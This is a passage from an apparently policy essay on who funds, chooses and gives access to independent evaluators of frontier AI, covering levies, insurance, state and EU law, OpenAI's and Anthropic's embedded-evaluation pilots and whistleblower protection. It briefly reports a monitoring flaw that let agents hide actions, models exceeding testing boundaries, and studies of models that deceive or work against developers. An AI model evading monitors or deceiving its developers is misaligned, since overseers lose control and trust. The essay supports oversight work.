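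Financial auditing shows both the danger of having companies pay their own evaluators and a partial remedy. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the energy company Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions for consulting. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors may sell their clients and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

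Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that developers cannot shop for easy terms, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problems well but also have an interest in the market growing. In the calculation above, an auditor of auditors raises the chance of getting caught but does not remove the fear of losing the client. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

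Consulting already creates conflicts of interest in AI evaluation. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to help set up embedded evaluation. Accenture has a business group that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models, so a damning evaluation could hurt its sales. Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A rule for AI should also cover verifiers that resell a developer's products.

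### Insurers with their own money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would judge how dangerous a developer's models are and would lose its own capital if it judged badly. According to the Institute for Law and AI, which republished the essay, insurers reduce risks out of self-interest. Lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and every accident an insurer prevents after selling a policy saves it money.

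In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick, taught them how to prevent fires and improved firefighters' equipment. Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they stand to benefit from the use of insurance to make AI secure.

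A developer would still choose its insurer and could move to a more lenient one, but a lenient insurer loses money if something goes wrong. This makes insurance better than an ordinary client-paid audit when the insurer can see the risk and afford the loss.

Both conditions are doubtful now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still mostly learned to price the risk instead of making customers reduce it. Some insurers would rather avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.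 A law could force developers to open their records to insurers, but forcing insurers to offer cover would be harder.

The size of the possible losses is a more basic problem. An insurer with a $200 million policy loses the same amount whether an accident causes $200 million in damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. There are several proposals for dealing with this:

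- Trout (2024) would have the government cover disasters and charge large developers a compulsory premium based on their risk. One of his reasons is the cost that a disaster would leave governments to pay, though he notes that this reason does not apply to threats to human survival, which no government could pay for.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer and lose their money if a defined disaster happened.
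- Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making rival developers share the liability for one another's disasters. They might then monitor each other and form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done.

Shared liability would give developers a strong reason to stop a reckless competitor. But it would also let them judge one another's models, the conflict of interest that the rule on benchmark authors is meant to prevent. Insurance seems most useful as a second opinion and a source of compensation, while someone else does the decisive evaluation.

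### Non-profits that depend on donors

A non-profit evaluator with enough donations does not need developers' fees. METR largely works this way, although it accepts free computing. But a developer can decide whether to invite a non-profit evaluator, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that most outside evaluations happen because a developer has volunteered for or bought one. Donors also have power because they can stop giving, and some have a stake in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led one of Anthropic's first investment rounds. Non-profits should therefore disclose their donors' holdings in AI companies along with their own.

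The money is also small by the industry's standards. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, announced about $17 million for METR in 2024. Koivula and Tlaie put each leading AI company's capital spending in 2025 at between $19 billion and $100 billion, so even the lowest spender would spend the equivalent of METR's grant in about eight hours. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors started an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million. By comparison, Kalkar and colleagues note that Meta initially gave $130 million over six years, or nearly $22 million a year, to its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its social networks.

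Koivula and Tlaie think donations are too unpredictable to support a whole system of evaluation. This seems right, but donors can pay for work that no official body wants, such as checking whether the official evaluators are any good.

### A levy and assigned evaluators

The remaining option is to collect money from developers and have someone else spend it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. They estimate that each leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million a year, roughly what a large US company pays for its financial audit. Four companies paying $30 million each would provide $120 million a year, about seven times METR's grant.

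But capital spending is a poor basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so part of the spending on their behalf appears in other companies' accounts. The estimate also includes capital spending unrelated to general-purpose AI. A levy on the computing power used to develop frontier models, whether owned or rented, would be fairer and harder to avoid.

Koivula and Tlaie would start with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company could then threaten to leave whenever it disliked an evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, which would work roughly as follows:

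1. A law makes developers pay in advance, on a sliding scale, and a public body approves the budget.
2. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, invites them to bid by submitting a test plan. Developers have no role in governing it.
3. An allocation committee considers competence and conflicts of interest before price, and rotates the work if several bidders qualify.
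4. The developer may object because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages. The fee does not depend on the verdict or on how many faults the evaluator finds.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto.

The reserve would provide the checks that, in the calculation, made careful work worthwhile. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists support pooled payment. Some of Kalkar's co-authors work for organisations that could bid for the money, so their support is not entirely disinterested either.

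Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB as a precedent for compulsory fees. The precedent is only partial, because those fees fund the PCAOB's supervision of auditors, whom companies still hire themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

The administrator would become powerful, since evaluators would depend on it instead of on developers. If the industry or a hostile government gained control of it, every evaluator would come under pressure at once. Fixed terms for the committee and published reasons for each assignment would help prevent this. The administrator could also assign an evaluator who doesn't understand the model. Letting evaluators stay with one developer for two or three years before rotating would give them time to learn its systems.

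Assigning evaluators to developers achieves less when there are few evaluators to choose from. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. If five organisations have the same outlook, choosing among them at random will not bring in a different one. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore spend part of the fund on training and new entrants.

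The table shows who would hold each power under the five options:

| Option | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Can dismiss the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Government | Unsettled, taxpayers or developers | President or Congress |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, or the government by revoking the licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Developer, by changing insurer |
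| Donor-funded non-profits | Developer, by granting access | Donors | Developer or donors |
| Levy with assignment | Fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Fund administrator or licensing body |

The levy looks best for routine evaluations because the industry pays for them but no company chooses its own evaluator. A levy doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, so it would need to work alongside a public agency that has that power.

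### The law in December 2026

Most of the main US and EU laws on frontier AI either leave evaluation voluntary or let the developer choose the evaluator. None assigns evaluators to developers or pays the evaluators from a common fund.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September. The AI Frontiers essay was written before then and treats one of them, SB 813, as having failed. The version that passed is much weaker than the original. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have made courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care. A later draft would have had the state write a minimum standard and an advanced one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

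The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither provision. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. No developer has to hire an IVO, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. One criterion the agency must consider would let an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, if payment does not depend on the result. This condition stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still give next year's contract to someone else, which was the larger pressure in the calculation.

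The agency must also create working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not stop these engineers from helping to write criteria for the organisations that will evaluate their employers.

From 2029, the other law, AB 1405, will allow only registered AI auditors to carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. Newsom has since ordered the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 2027 and to open the register that year.

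CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", but neither law requires a frontier developer to commission an audit. A separate California law, covered in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, does require companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits.

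Other states have taken different approaches, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Connecticut passed a law in May that creates a pilot with up to five approved IVOs. Taking part is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study. Illinois has the strictest law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law does not name a body to decide who qualifies. If an auditor paid by the developer does not count as financially independent, Illinois may need something like a levy.

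In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The AI Frontiers essay predicts that developers will choose and pay the IVOs. A representative called for a committee vote in September, but the bill has not become law. An earlier federal draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract more evaluators to the market, but it would also weaken their incentive to avoid careless false passes. A better law would bar developers from suing evaluators over an honest fail, but keep evaluators liable to people harmed by a negligent pass.

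The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. There are two exceptions. Signatories can skip the independent testing if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer chooses the evaluator and negotiates the fee, so a company that offers poor terms could receive no suitable applications and then rely on the second exception.

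## Securing evaluators' access and their freedom to publish

An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor pays can still fail if the developer decides what it sees or publishes. If it can only talk to the finished chatbot, it can't tell whether training rewarded lying. Access inside the company might reveal this, but the evaluator can't warn the public unless it is free to publish what it finds.

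### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

Access ranges from what any customer has to what a senior employee has:

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a released model | How skilled the model is and whether it refuses dangerous requests | Everything that happened before release |
| Unreleased versions, sometimes with safeguards off and the model's reasoning visible | Whether the model is dangerous before launch | How the company trained it, and whether the final version behaves the same way |
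| Training material, such as data, code, rewards and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Whether training encouraged deception, or included the test's questions | What the model does when the company's own staff use it |
| Internal records, such as monitoring logs and incident reports | Whether models have tried to escape control, and how often | Events that nobody recorded |
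| Staff and their internal messages | Whether the company follows its own safety rules, and which warnings it ignored | How candid the staff are |

Most outside testing belongs in the upper rows of the table. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) offered safety researchers access to forthcoming models over the internet and allowed OpenAI to review their prompts and end their access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received early versions of one company's model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it read the model's reasoning but relied partly on OpenAI's account of the pressures the model had faced in training.

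Deeper access can reveal problems that chatting with a model would not. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

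Permission to look is not enough if there is too much to look at. Suppose a model tries to evade its monitors in one of every 100,000 internal sessions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions include at least one attempt is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

With 10,000 sessions, the chance is about 10%. Reaching 95% takes about 300,000 sessions, so six people working for four months would each have to read more than 600 a day. They could start with sessions that the company's monitors flagged, but then they would miss whatever the monitors missed. An evaluator therefore also needs search tools, computing power and time.

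### What an access agreement has to settle

The agreement between a developer and an evaluator should answer at least these questions:

1. **Scope:** Which models, periods and safety claims does the evaluation cover, and who can widen it after an unexpected finding?
2. **Time:** When does access start, how long does it last, and does enough time remain before the release decision?
3. **Contact with staff:** Can evaluators speak to anyone they choose, without a manager present or informed?
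4. **Editorial control:** Who decides what the report concludes and how it is worded?
5. **Redaction:** On what grounds can the developer remove material, for how long, and can the evaluator reveal that something is missing?
6. **Confidentiality:** What may evaluators tell the developer's board, a regulator or one another?
7. **Termination:** Who can end the work early, and does the evaluator keep the right to publish what it has already found?

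A generous answer to one question can be worthless if the answer to another is restrictive. For example, full editorial control doesn't help much if the scope excludes the model that caused the incident. In the July and August exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

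### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators on at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and do not make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest.
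2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. It lets them reveal where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and contract terms. They can speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board and other oversight bodies. The company can delay publication only through a time-limited redaction process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
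4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable methods. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools and offices. They can talk to relevant employees one-on-one. Customers' and other third parties' sensitive data can stay off limits.

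The last condition is useful because outsiders can test it by asking what the developer's own risk team sees and comparing that with what evaluators see. However, a company that withholds information from its risk team could withhold the same information from evaluators without breaking the condition.

Other parts of the letter are vague, since it does not define "significant" business or limit how long a redaction can last. The signatories want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced" and cite the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example, but a developer that ignores the letter faces no penalty. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit from better access. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious reasons to want more evaluation work.

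### Anthropic's pledge and its agreement with Accenture

Six days before the letter, Amodei had called on all frontier developers to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to report incidents, check that companies keep their safety commitments and assess whether models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. Altman promised that OpenAI would give similar access.

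Anthropic named Accenture as a partner on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

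The promise is broad, but Anthropic said many details were still unsettled and no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also seems to fail the Forum's first condition, because part of its business is helping clients use Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive. Anthropic said it would name other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture would work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks question whether METR is independent, given its connections to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that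 neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, but that wouldn't address concerns about friendships with Anthropic's staff or investors.

### What OpenAI's four evaluators may see

Later in September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. They include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: METR, Apollo, Transluce, which tests AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings (interpretability research).

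Two of the assessments concern reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of each assignment:

| Evaluator | Question | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training changes, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
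| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second, broader assessment of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
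| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR can choose its own priorities within the run. But in October it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with access to code and tools comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Transluce and OpenAI plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work than oversight. This seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

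### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has given the most detailed public account of its terms. It will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert human control and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls evaluators' right to explain the conditions and limits of their work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

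OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise. However, OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the ban on hiding unfavourable information also covers withheld material, but Apollo will find it hard to recognise a violation in material it has never seen.

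An extra rule applies to information from employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the logs fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learns from its staff.

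Apollo can only have substantive conversations with employees on an approved list. It can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who thinks a manager is hiding something would have to let the company know about the conversation first, and many would probably keep quiet.

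### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. Employees can point out what an outsider has overlooked. She also noted that none of the evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Without it, an evaluator can read the final safety report but may never learn that some engineers disagreed with it.

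thezvi makes what may be the most important criticism: none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

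OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may also receive source code and training data, and that OpenAI also counts the programme towards its White House commitments.

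Both sides have a point. The access goes well beyond what most outside testers have had, but employees don't normally need their company's permission to talk to a colleague. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

The disagreement grew in early December. According to Infobae's Spanish-language article *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the promised access and had reduced the whole scope of the audit to "part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access, and that Apollo could ask for more. Evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff.

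Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But a narrow scope would matter a great deal for Apollo's question, because even if Apollo found no sign that the run rewarded deception, which would be a real problem, another phase of training or another model could still have that problem. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result.

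A public access log would settle most disputes like this one. The evaluator would record each request, its date, the developer's answer and the reason for any refusal. Sensitive details could stay out of the public copy.

### How the two programmes compare with the Forum's conditions

| Condition | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Accenture has other business tied to Anthropic |
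| Several viewpoints | Four organisations, all focused on model behaviour and safeguards | Accenture named in September, METR in talks, others promised |
| Openness | Apollo can describe its limits, but OpenAI can seek redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Reporting rules unsettled in September |
| Protection from retaliation | A procedure for disputes, but evaluators need OpenAI's agreement for further work | Unsettled |
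| Employee-level access | Not met: approved staff, no Slack, narrow assignments | Promised, with details unsettled |

OpenAI looks worse in some rows partly because it and its evaluators published terms that people could criticise. Anthropic's promise sounds stronger, but it will deserve more credit only if Accenture's eventual contract matches it.

### Why developers want limits

Outside testing can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two external testing partners had found incidents in which models exceeded their intended testing boundaries. Some outside tests involve deliberately lowering a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Publishing an unrepaired flaw in a monitoring system could also help an AI agent with internet access evade that system.

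Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Good evaluators are scarce, so the same people may see several competitors' secrets within a year. Privacy is another concern, because training data and logs can contain customers' conversations, and a company's internal messages will include discussions of medical leave and legal advice along with arguments about safety.

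The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This avoids wasting scarce expertise on harmless models, but it also lets a developer avoid outside scrutiny when it expects bad results.

Most of these concerns are better reasons to set conditions on access than to refuse it. During the summer exercise, the evaluators worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and someone accompanied them on site. These precautions make theft harder, but they could also let the company see what the evaluators are investigating. An agreement should bar the developer's managers from reading evaluators' notes and searches, and assign a separate security team to check the devices for leaks. Before evaluators search the safety-related Slack channels, a lawyer who works for neither side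 could remove personal and legally privileged messages. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which address some of the risk that evaluators will move to a rival.

### Tiered disclosure and a price for refusing access

Tiered disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a simple version. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then published a joint report. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developers decided which non-public information METR could 
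disclose.

A scheme with legal consequences could use these tiers instead:

- The public sees the conclusion, the methods, the agreement's terms, the access log and a reason for every redaction.
- The regulator and the developer's board receive the full report with its evidence.
- Raw transcripts, code and customer data stay at the developer's site, where the evaluator and anyone checking its work can inspect them.

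An independent reviewer would decide disputed redactions. How long a redaction lasts should depend on what it protects. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a similar delay would suit a flaw in a monitoring system. The delay makes little sense for a finding that training rewarded deception, because publishing it doesn't help an attacker. OpenAI's principle of allowing time for repairs is reasonable for dangerous details but too broad if it delays every finding.

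Funding rules also need to account for blocked access. The levy described earlier would pay evaluators as they complete each stage, so a developer could leave them unpaid by blocking one. It would be better to pay evaluators for the time they lose waiting and charge the developer for it. A developer that refuses access should get no refund.

Money alone won't secure access, because a month of an evaluator's time costs very little compared with a delayed launch. The scheme should therefore record any claim the evaluator could not check as "unverified", never as a pass. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to restrict access until the only possible verdict is "inconclusive".

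### Who is left out

All of this assumes that a developer is willing to invite the evaluator. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine groups with much less bargaining power. They distinguish design authority (control over what a test measures and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs). Their framework covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, whether the resources are good enough, and whether evaluators can choose targets, publish and continue without someone else's approval.

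They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Projects were at most partly independent when Africans designed the test but outsiders controlled the infrastructure for running it. Only two projects were highly independent, and both controlled their own resources. One of them, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of processor time for its main study, which a grant paid for. None of the projects documented access to models before release, so their evidence arrived after the developers had made their decisions.

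Government institutes can be in a similar position. In a 2025 joint exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institutes ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools. Lack of money doesn't fully explain this arrangement, since Canada also has no documented record of running models in any of the network's three published exercises.

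Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, so they couldn't tell whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. They also define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, which, as they acknowledge, builds in some connection between independence and control of infrastructure. Still, their distinction applies surprisingly well to wealthier evaluators. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI chooses, but OpenAI controls the models, the computers and whether METR can return.

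For joint exercises, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish. They also recommend renewable access that lasts several years. Embedded programmes could adopt these ideas by reserving some evaluation time for qualified groups that the developer has never worked with. Many of these groups can't send six people to a developer's offices for four months, so they would need secure remote access and a budget for computing. To test whether a model helps scammers in Kiswahili, for example, a group needs access before the model goes on sale, though perhaps not the company's source code.

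## Giving opponents information, standing and protection

Suppose an evaluator with full access correctly reports that a developer's monitoring misses one in five of its agents' attempts to escape their sandbox. The developer promises to look into it and continues training. The report will change little unless somebody outside the company's management can use it to demand a better answer.

That person needs information about what happened. They also need standing, meaning a right to complain to somebody who has to respond, and protection against losing a job, an account or a lot of money for having complained. Few of the likely opponents have all of these:

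| Opponent | Information | Standing | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Excellent | Mostly inside the company | Partial, and weakest for contact with outsiders |
| Outside researchers | What a customer can see | They can publish, but nobody has to reply | Depends on the developer's terms |
| Affected people | Often none until someone notifies them | A lawsuit, if they can prove their own loss | Same as for any plaintiff |
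| Rival developers | Good technical knowledge | Good, since they can afford lawyers | Good |
| Civil-society groups | Public documents and leaks | Narrow | Weak against expensive legal demands |
| Public prosecutors | They can compel it, slowly | Strong | Strong, except against political pressure |

### What the law protects employees for saying

Employees usually learn about a problem first. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that energy companies had unusual insight into climate change and did not fully share it with policymakers or the public. The report recommends clear whistleblower protections so that AI companies cannot control information in the same way.

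California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act relies on an older whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

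| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a similar colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU AI Act and directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and suppliers' workers | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
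| Federal bill | Current and former staff and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

SB 53 strongly protects the people it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

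But it covers few people and few dangers. A "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An office manager who overhears something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

The EU rules protect more people, and they allow someone to go public if the authorities do nothing for three months, or six in some cases. They do much less for a researcher in San Francisco, because European employment law does not normally apply to dismissals in the United States. The federal bill would fill many of these gaps and also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive the protection.

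None of these laws names an outside evaluator as someone an employee can safely report concerns to. The EU directive comes closest, since it lets a company appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. A law could require frontier developers to give their evaluators that role.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the attack too.

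*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes the events before the dismissals. In early September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal. Greenblatt was then Redwood's chief scientist, and METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

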